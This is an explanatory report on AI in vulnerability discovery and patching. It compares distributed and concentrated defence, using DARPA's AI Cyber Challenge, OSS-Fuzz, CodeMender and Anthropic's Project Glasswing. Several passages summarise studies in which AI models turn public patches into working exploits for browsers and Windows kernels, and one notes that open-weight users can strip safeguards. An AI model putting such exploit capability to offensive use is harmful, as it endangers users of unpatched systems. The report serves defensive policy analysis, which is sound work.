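# Should defensive AI be widely distributed or left to a few well-secured operators?

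## The two models, and the steps from finding a flaw to removing it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a computer program that lets an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch, or fix, is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. The routine of defence has hardly changed in decades. Somebody finds a flaw, somebody repairs the program, and then everyone who runs it has to install the repaired version.

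AI has made the first part of that routine much easier. Agents built on large language models now find flaws in real software, and prove that they are real, without human help. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and compares it with a decade of public records. It reports 89,749 new CVE records, the public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities, from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Under 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder. Most records name no tool, so that share is a minimum, and nobody yet knows how much of the increase AI caused. Repair did not speed up to match. At the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

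The two models differ in who holds the strong tools and who does the rest of the work. In distributed defence, many organisations use their own tools to find, fix and patch flaws in what they run. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the fullest version of this model, a network in which companies' AI agents find flaws and write patches even for products bought from others, without waiting for the vendor. In concentrated defence, a few well-secured operators find flaws, write fixes or block attacks on behalf of many users. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives its strongest model to selected organisations, is closer to this model. Concentrated effort naturally suits shared infrastructure, meaning software and services on which very many organisations depend, such as the Linux kernel or a large cloud provider.

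Defensive tools can be concentrated in a few hands without the work being concentrated, and vice versa. A developer may give a model to only a handful of firms, but every fix they produce has to reach machines that other people run. A network operator can block an attack on many websites without a special model. Restricting the tools also seems to delay wider access to similar capabilities by months rather than years. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), appeared four months after Anthropic gave partners its restricted Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

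### Six steps

In an invented example, a free library for decoding pictures reads the width written in the picture file and, without checking it, copies that many bytes into a space that may be too small. Web browsers, phones and a hospital's X-ray viewer all contain a copy of the library. A picture with a false width overwrites memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to run their own code.

The first step is finding. A person or a tool reads the code, or feeds it odd inputs, and flags the copying routine. This unchecked suspicion is called a candidate finding. The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, whether it is new, and how serious it is. The usual proof is an input that triggers the flaw, here a picture that crashes the decoder. Candidates vary widely in quality. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5% at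 one open-source project in 2025 to 97% at another.

Then the finder reports the flaw to the maintainer, who looks after the project and decides which changes go in. The maintainer has to triage it again. How the finder submits the report seems to matter a good deal. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the reports from small, curated efforts and 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. The low fix rate for bulk reports predates language models, and the programmes differ in targets and severity, so how reports are submitted does not explain the whole gap.

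The fix may be one line that compares the picture's width with the space available. It may also miss the same mistake with the picture's height. Li and Paxson found in 2017 that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not completely removed the vulnerability.

Releasing a fix for shared code usually takes more than one step. The library's maintainers publish corrected code, and then the browser maker, the phone maker and the X-ray firm must each build it into their own product and ship an update. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, observed that the gap between the maintainers' release and these updates considerably lengthens a flaw's life, and that for the user nothing is fixed until the update is on the device. The last step is installation. The browser may update itself overnight, but a technician has to update the X-ray viewer during a maintenance window.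 Patch delay is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system.

### How long a flaw stays private

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes the details only after a fix is released or an agreed period, commonly 90 days, has passed. The deadline is a compromise between speeding up fixes and limiting attacks. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* summarises research by Arora and colleagues in which vendors responded faster to public disclosure than to private disclosure, but attacks also increased.

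Project Zero's rule is the best-known version. Google Project Zero (2019) states in the text sent with each report that the report becomes public after 90 days or, if a fix reaches users sooner, 30 days after the fix. The extra 30 days give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021), and the same policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. The 90-day deadline is still in use. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, gives a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws reported to Apple on 30 October.

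Anthropic is leaving the 90-day norm. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days before disclosure for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write fixes, and a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held unknown flaws in a year, or about 1.4% in 90 days. At that rate, there is little risk that someone else will find a flaw while it is kept secret, but the risk now seems higher. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026, with attempts to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux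 maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

But a 30-day limit requires vendors to fix flaws three to four times as fast as the Zero Day Initiative's median. Some can. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credit an AI system with the discovery. A volunteer project may miss the deadline, and then the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* eases the rule for such cases. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, reports include a candidate patch where possible, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before it sends many findings to one project. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details until 30 days after a patch.

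### Why a fix also helps the attacker

Withholding the technical details gives limited protection because the fix itself is public. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In the invented case, the only difference is a new check on the picture's width, so the attacker would soon think to try a picture with a false width. This method, called patch diffing, works on both source code and compiled programs, though compiled code lacks variable names and comments and is much harder to read.

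Until recently, experts needed days or weeks to turn a patch into a working exploit, and defenders used that time to install updates. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models shorten this process. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had put the fix for that first flaw in its public code 18 days before it shipped the repaired browser. The model also built eight exploits from a set of 21 Windows kernel flaws, for about $2,000 each, using compiled programs and Microsoft's short advisories but no source code. The Firefox tests ran against the JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser, and a real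 attack also needs a way to reach victims and avoid detection.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exploit flaws more often when they have the patch. The agents received only compiled programs, with no description of the flaw. Of 20 tasks, the strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, exploited two when it had only the old version and five when it also had the patched version. With so few tasks, the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Over all 100 tasks, the agent triggered the flaw in 88 and exploited it in 20. When the researchers switched on standard hardening, it could repeat only two of those 20 exploits.

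Such work no longer needs a restricted model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, using fixes that were public but not yet shipped. Attackers in general have not visibly caught up with the laboratories, however. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a vulnerability's public record to its listing in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has stayed at two to five days every year since 2022.

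### Best shot, weakest link, total effort

Whether a few should do a job for everyone depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists have studied this question for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. They usually assumed that contributions add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contribution provides, as with a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only what the largest single contribution provides, and the others add nothing.

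*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies the three cases to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, the task is total-effort. If attackers cross at the lowest point, it is weakest-link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is best-shot. In the model, each party chooses its effort by weighing its own benefit against its own cost. In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for all, since nobody gains by exceeding it.

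As a made-up example, suppose that ten organisations each value a working system at 1, that effort x makes it work with probability 1 − e^(−x), and that a unit of effort costs nine of them 0.1 and the tenth 0.5. If efforts add up, the system works 90% of the time. If the weakest link decides, it works at most 50% of the time, a limit set by the tenth organisation alone. The best outcome for all ten together would be 99% in the first case and 86% in the second. Adding participants improves the outcome in Varian's total-effort case, because the chance of having a very capable one rises, and worsens it in the weakest-link case, because the chance of having a very incapable one rises too.

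Hirshleifer showed that people under-provide most in best-shot tasks, where only the best effort counts and everyone hopes someone else will make it, and least in weakest-link tasks, where the result depends on the worst effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in laboratory experiments. A best-shot task therefore suits a concentrated operator, but someone has to pay that operator. A weakest-link task needs help for those who lag behind, or a standard that binds them. Varian's remedy for weakest-link tasks is a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it.

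We can make a first guess about which kind each of the six steps resembles, but there is a reason to doubt each guess.

| Step | First guess | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Best-shot: one finder of a flaw in shared code serves every user | Flaws in private code and settings that only the owner can search |
| Triage | Total-effort: every checked report shortens the queue | A shared team or tool that checks for many projects at once |
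| Reporting | Best-shot: one clear report is enough | Silence before the fix, which fails if any one informed party talks |
| Writing the fix | Best-shot: one patch serves every copy | Old or modified versions that each need a patch of their own |
| Releasing | Best-shot where one vendor updates all copies | Long supply chains, where users wait for the slowest firm |
| Installing | Weakest-link: one unpatched machine lets the attacker in | Harm that grows with the number of open machines |

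Anderson and Moore made a similar mapping for software development. They treated programming as weakest-link, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, and testing as total-effort. They concluded that companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

Installing is the hardest of the six steps to match to a model. The weakest-link model fits well inside one company's network, because an intruder who gets into a forgotten server can often move on from there. It fits badly across the internet, where breaking into one unpatched machine does not usually give access to a neighbour's, and the damage adds up machine by machine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the earlier paper, covers intermediate cases with a formula that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce the plain sum,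 and putting all the weight on the smallest produces the weakest link. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a fourth type to the three, the "weakest target", to cover attacks ranging from insider threats to aggressive worms.

### Counting exposure

If damage adds up across machines, the useful measure is exposure, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the average number of days they stay vulnerable. Suppose, for illustration, that a million machines need a fix and that every 30 days, half of the machines still without it install it. After t days, the share still vulnerable is 2^(−t/30). Integrating that share over time gives a mean delay of 30/ln 2, or 43.3 days, which is longer than the half-life because some machines take much longer to install the fix. Exposure is then 43.3 million machine-days.

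A central operator might reduce it by shielding 60% of the machines within a day, for instance by filtering the attack out of network traffic. Or every owner might reduce it by halving the delay.

| Case | Exposure, million machine-days | Of which on the unshielded 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.3 | 17.3 |
| 60% shielded within a day | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| Everyone's delay halved | 21.6 | 8.7 |
| Both | 9.3 | 8.7 |

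With these numbers, shielding does better on the total whenever it covers more than about 51% of machines. It does nothing for the 40% of machines it doesn't cover, which account for almost all of the remaining total.

The comparison depends on the assumption that shielded and unshielded owners patch equally fast. If the shielded 60% are the well-run organisations, with a patching half-life of 15 days, and the others have a half-life of 52.5 days, the starting exposure is the same 43.3 million, but shielding cuts it only to 30.9 million. Halving everyone's delay still cuts it to 21.6 million, so that becomes the better choice.

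The installation curve is also a simplification. Its half-life of 30 days is realistic enough. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable hosts in which half had the patch after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones. But the curve probably has the slowest machines patched too early. It is exponential, so 90% of machines have the fix after 100 days, whereas Kotzias and colleagues found in 2019 that reaching 90% can take more than six months in companies.

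The other large assumption is that an exploit exists from the day of release, which was often not the case under the old conditions. If the exploit arrives 59 days later, as with WannaCry, only about a quarter of the machines are still vulnerable and exposure falls to 11.1 million machine-days. Moving the exploit from day 59 to day zero nearly quadruples exposure, even though defenders are no slower.

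The sum starts at release, so it leaves out the private period before the fix. If no attacker knows of the flaw, that period adds no exposure. If an attacker has found it independently by the day of the report, all million machines are exposed every day until release. A full 90-day window then adds 90 million machine-days, about twice the total for the slow installation that follows.

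## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and Google's OSS-Fuzz: automated bug-finding run for everyone

If finding flaws in shared code is a best-shot task, one good search can serve every user. Since 2016, Google's free OSS-Fuzz service has tested open-source projects on Google's machines and reported failures to their maintainers. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that both find flaws and write the fixes.

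Both rely on fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed inputs until it fails. A fuzzer for the picture decoder in the earlier example would start with a few valid pictures, change some bytes and run the decoder on them. When a changed picture makes the decoder run code that earlier pictures had not reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. The fuzzer is likely to try a false width eventually. Checks compiled into the decoder, called sanitizers, stop it as soon as it writes outside its own memory. Each finding comes with an input that makes the program fail, so there are few false alarms.

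### What OSS-Fuzz does, and what it leaves to projects

A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the part of the library under test. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz divides the work. A project's developers write the harnesses and upload build instructions. Google's machines build the project and fuzz the new version, by default once a day according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). If the new version crashes, the system files a private report with the crash data, a severity estimate and the range of code changes in which the bug appeared. Anthropic's OSS Scanner follows the same pattern.

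Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page reports over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs found and fixed by May 2025. Shirai and colleagues counted 68,495 reports by mid-June 2025, of which 93% were marked "fixed" or "won't fix". They also counted 1,311 enrolled projects in September 2025, only 563 of which had ten or more reports. They think a project where OSS-Fuzz finds almost nothing over a long period probably has a faulty configuration or harnesses that reach little of its code. So the central service still depends on work that each project has to do itself.

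In August 2023, Google began taking over some of that work by using language models to write harnesses. By November 2024, the new harnesses covered an extra 370,000 lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects (The Hacker News, 2024). One of them exposed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

Maintainers seem to fix these bugs quickly. Keller and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, studied 44,102 reports made public before March 2022 and found a median of two days from detection to fix. An earlier analysis of 23,907 bugs by Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, put the median at 5.3 days. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Zero Day Initiative's median of about 100 days, because many OSS-Fuzz bugs come from recent code changes, which the developer who made them can usually repair easily.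 Shirai and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which such changes had introduced about 77% of some 23,000 bugs. Bugs that appear only on some runs are harder to fix, and developers are less likely to fix them. Both OSS-Fuzz medians predate the recent surge in reports, so they may no longer hold.

These times end when the project fixes its own code, and OSS-Fuzz gives users little time to install the new version before the bug becomes public. Under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* for the service, a report becomes public after 90 days or when the fix is released, whichever comes first, without the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows. Ding and Le Goues also found that people rarely requested CVE identifiers for the vulnerabilities, so a company that tracked only CVEs would often not have known that it needed to update. OSS-Fuzz now publishes its security bugs automatically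 in OSV, a public vulnerability database, which helps companies whose tools check it.

### The August 2025 final

DARPA's competition drew 42 teams, seven of which reached the final. The most detailed account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code. Members of the winning team led the study, though the organisers took part and all the finalists could review drafts.

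The scored tasks used 24 real open-source projects, including curl, systemd, Wireshark and the Java library PDFBox. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of the code, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They modelled most of these flaws by hand on old vulnerabilities, because a language model might have memorised the real ones. In 16 tasks a flaw could be anywhere in the project, while in the other 32 the system examined a proposed code change, as a maintainer would. Each system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

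A working fix earned three to six points, while a proof of a flaw (an input that triggers it) earned only one or two. Systems could earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from a code-checking tool was real. They could also gain up to seven points for correctly linking the proof, fix and warning for the same flaw, or lose up to seven for linking them wrongly. Points shrank by up to half as the deadline approached, and low accuracy reduced a system's total. The organisers based these scores on how much of a maintainer's time a submission would save or waste.

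DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now reports that the seven finalist systems together found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. At least one system found each of 54 flaws, and at least one patched each of 43. The 54 million lines of code are also a combined total. The results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give older figures of 77% and 61%, from before the organisers corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but it is a share of the 63 planted. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they found.

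No single system did nearly as well. The table gives each system's results, excluding duplicates, calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| System (team) | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 6 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 5 | $39,600 |
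| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 43 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain (all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain) | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 46 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 1 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $7,800 |

Atlantis fixed at most about half of the planted flaws, since some of its correct patches may have been for other flaws. Together, the seven systems submitted 202 patches, of which 99 were correct. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted most of the wrong ones, largely in bursts on a few tasks.

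Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to reliability, so the scores are a limited measure of how good the methods were. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive until about the time a Wireshark task arrived that needed roughly a terabyte of disk space, and then their scores levelled off. Some of the planted flaws were also not hard. In a later laboratory test, ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, patched 33 when the researchers gave it the crashing inputs. A system that reliably did just these two things could have finished in the top three.

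DARPA's figure of $152 per task also needs care. In the slides, it is the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a judged warning or a linked set. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, but the seven teams made only about 590 submissions that were not duplicates. The figure probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of one planted flaw. Dividing the teams' spending by their 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch, though that money also paid for all the proofs. This is more than 20 times the advertised figure, but it may still be cheap compared with a skilled engineer's time.

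### How Atlantis worked

Atlantis, the winner, combined many methods. The invented picture decoder might reject any file whose checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, is wrong. Random changes almost always break the checksum, so a plain fuzzer would rarely reach the flawed copying routine. Zhang and colleagues describe how Atlantis approached this kind of problem.

It began with test files the team had collected from OSS-Fuzz and GitHub before the competition. It matched them to each harness by input format, so a picture decoder would start with real pictures. Several fuzzers then ran in parallel and shared any input that reached new code. When they got stuck, a language model read the relevant code and wrote a Python script to produce inputs that would get past the obstacle. In the example, the script would change the width and then recompute the checksum. The fuzzers could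 then continue.

At the same time, Atlantis searched for bugs starting from the code. Language models and a conventional code analyser listed suspicious places, and an agent dropped those that no input could reach. For each remaining place, one agent built an input that reached it and another tried to make the program fail there. Both could use a debugger and see which code had run. The fuzzers used the agents' failed attempts as starting points, and the agents received fuzzer inputs that had reached a suspicious place without causing a failure.

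Once Atlantis had a crash to fix, up to eight patching agents of different designs worked on it until one produced a valid patch. The patched program had to compile, handle the crashing input without crashing, and pass the project's own tests. A language model also judged whether the patch fixed the cause or merely hid the crash. Because one patch often stopped several crashes, Atlantis ran each patch against every known crashing input before submitting it, to avoid sending the same fix twice.

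Language models seem to have helped most where inputs had to follow complicated rules. Plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 C flaws in the laboratory test but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a strict structure. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Most of these were in tasks that included a code change, which showed the system where to look. Nobody has run the systems with individual parts switched off, so how much each method contributed remains uncertain.

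### Real flaws in the competition code

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. In a later analysis, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12.

Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, then hired the security firm Ada Logics to check 27 candidate bugs before maintainers were told of them. Ada Logics reproduced all 27, but not all of them were security problems. The document library Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect errors of any kind on bad files, so an input that merely raises an error is not a vulnerability there. Projects had already fixed some of the other bugs, probably because the teams had shared their harnesses, which found the same bugs again before the checking was done. OSS-Fuzz had reported one earlier, and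 the project had not yet fixed it. A system that works only from the code can easily miss this context.

### Who used the released systems

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and all seven did. It also offered $1.4 million in further prizes, which would go to teams that had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

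More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its own supporting software around the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers then shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and couldn't examine a new project without that environment. Three teams had released standalone versions, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally.

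Chin and colleagues, who include members of the team that built Atlantis, then adapted its bug-finding parts to run on one ordinary server. This took about eight working days, so the main obstacle was packaging. They ran it on eight projects, each for up to 24 hours with a $50 language model budget, and found 10 new bugs. When they wrote, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six. Their software, OSS-CRS, accepts any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, so over 1,000 projects need no further preparation. For a project without a harness, developers have to write one first.

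The results improved after that, but largely the same people were getting them. By Woeste's count, Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, with nine fixed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other software. FuzzingBrain, the most active group, had reported 103 in 56 projects by its 2026 update, *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*. Maintainers had confirmed 70, of which 12 were still waiting for a fix to be merged. Much of the team's recent progress came from writing new harnesses for poorly tested code. The team also discarded 52 crashes from its work on Chrome's libraries before they reached a maintainer.

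The teams that built the original systems made all of these finds. This is only weak evidence that nobody else uses the tools, since maintainers may be running them privately, but it suggests that publishing the code was not enough to get the tools widely used. Somebody has to adapt them to each project, pay for the computing and check the output, and the people who wrote the tools are best able to do this.

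The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took in OSS-CRS in April 2026 to give it a permanent home. It also plans to provide people to check findings and patches before they reach maintainers. One reason, according to Diecks (2026) in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, is that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check.

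### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google has been adding AI to its central services. Big Sleep, an agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, looks for flaws by studying code much as a human researcher would. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in the database SQLite that OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release.

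Maintainers do not always welcome more bug reports. Chin and colleagues note that the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches and called the reports "CVE slop". CodeMender, another Google DeepMind agent, is meant to supply the missing patches. It traces a flaw to its cause, writes a fix and tests it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that major open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes by the end of its research phase.

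Since 29 July 2026 OSS-Fuzz has attached CodeMender patches to its reports, at first only for memory flaws in C and C++. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the system tests each patch in isolation, and a Google engineer also reviews it during the trial phase. Projects that restrict AI-written code receive no patches, and any project can opt out. Enrolled projects don't have to install or pay for anything, which removes most of the obstacles that held back the competition systems. Maintainers still decide whether to accept each patch. Google did not say at the launch how many they had accepted, so the effect on fix times is unknown.

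Google also sells CodeMender to companies, which can run it on their own code and test exploits in sandboxes they control. The agent therefore serves both concentrated and distributed defence. Google's cloud customers can use the standard models, but only governments and trusted partners in a pilot can use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model tuned for security work.

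## Project Glasswing: the strongest model given to selected organisations

Anthropic also restricts its strongest model to defenders it has chosen. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for programming, but did not release it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared unprecedented security risks and more large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing to search their own systems and open-source code.

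Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Under the selection rule in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on a partner's code must be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

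This rule suits best-shot tasks such as fixing shared code. It leaves out organisations that few others depend on, however weak their own defences. A small hospital benefits only when one of its suppliers finds a flaw, fixes it and gets the update onto the hospital's machines. The rule also leaves the choice of partners largely to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools.

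### The head-start argument

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with software, which implies that other developers will reach the same level. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release such models without safeguards against misuse. In May, it had said that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards for a public release. A public release in April would therefore have helped attackers and defenders at the same time. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as it works, while defenders must write, test and install a fix. Giving the model first to the people who maintain widely used code lets them fix some of it before attackers have a comparable model.

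How much this helps depends on how many fixes reach users before others catch up. The head start was probably shorter than Anthropic expected. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 appeared about two months after the June forecast and nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on browser flaws. The two models may not be equally capable overall, but users of GLM 5.3 can remove whatever safeguards it has.

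Some of the benefit lasts longer than the head start, because repaired flaws stay repaired. But published fixes also help attackers, so organisations that install updates slowly may gain little or even be worse off for a while. Anthropic treats selected access as temporary. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

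### What the partners found in their own software

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). After one month, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical, and most partners had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

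These numbers count flaws found, and there is much less information on fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also noted that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. None of these reports gives the number of known flaws the partners still had to fix.

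The totals have grown a great deal since May. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, put the number of verified vulnerabilities found in Project Glasswing by October at over 129,000. That is more than all the CVEs published between January and early November, so most of the flaws are probably in private code or still secret. The May figure covered only serious flaws, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

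The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how a participant used the model. The foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories in three days in August with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Beforehand, 75 project committees wrote threat models for more than 180 repositories. A threat model states which parts of a program matter most, whom the program trusts and which problems the project considers out of scope. For the picture decoder in the earlier example, it might say that picture files can come from anyone but the settings file comes only from the administrator. The scanner then doesn't spend time on flaws that only an administrator could use.

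Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one. The foundation reports few false positives but gives no rate. Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. The reports ranked flaws by urgency in normal use so that volunteers did not start with serious-looking flaws in code nobody reaches. The scanning was done centrally, but the projects supplied the context and still have to decide on each finding and fix it. Repairs were under way when the foundation published its account.

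### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic also searches open-source code itself, and outsiders can follow its findings from one step to the next. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects by May and have since used newer models. Six outside security firms check findings by reproducing the bug, judging its severity and writing a report for the maintainer. Some findings go to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers asked to receive every finding.

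Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard, which it last updated on 2 November. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and Anthropic's May update.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
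| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of which sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day, the firms reviewed about 27 and maintainers patched about three. At that pace the firms would need more than three years to review the 31,590 candidates still waiting, even if no new ones arrived.

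Reporting is now a bottleneck as well as review. By November the firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through the firms. Up to about 4,100 confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer, compared with about 1,260 in May. Some of these are duplicates or bugs that a maintainer would not bother to fix, since Anthropic counts both as real, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

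Patching is the slowest step. Anthropic gave several reasons for this in May. One was that the 90 days maintainers normally have before disclosure had only just begun. By early September, those 90 days had passed for all 1,596 reports in the May count, yet the dashboard showed 421 patches in total, which could cover at most 26% of them. Anthropic also said that it had probably missed some patches, because maintainers often fix bugs without announcing them, and that projects were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Overload fits the later numbers well, because maintainers patched three to four findings a day both before and after early September, although the number of reports more than tripled between May and November.

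Anthropic's May average of two weeks to patch a serious bug doesn't contradict this. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported by then, and the average leaves out slower cases that were still unpatched.

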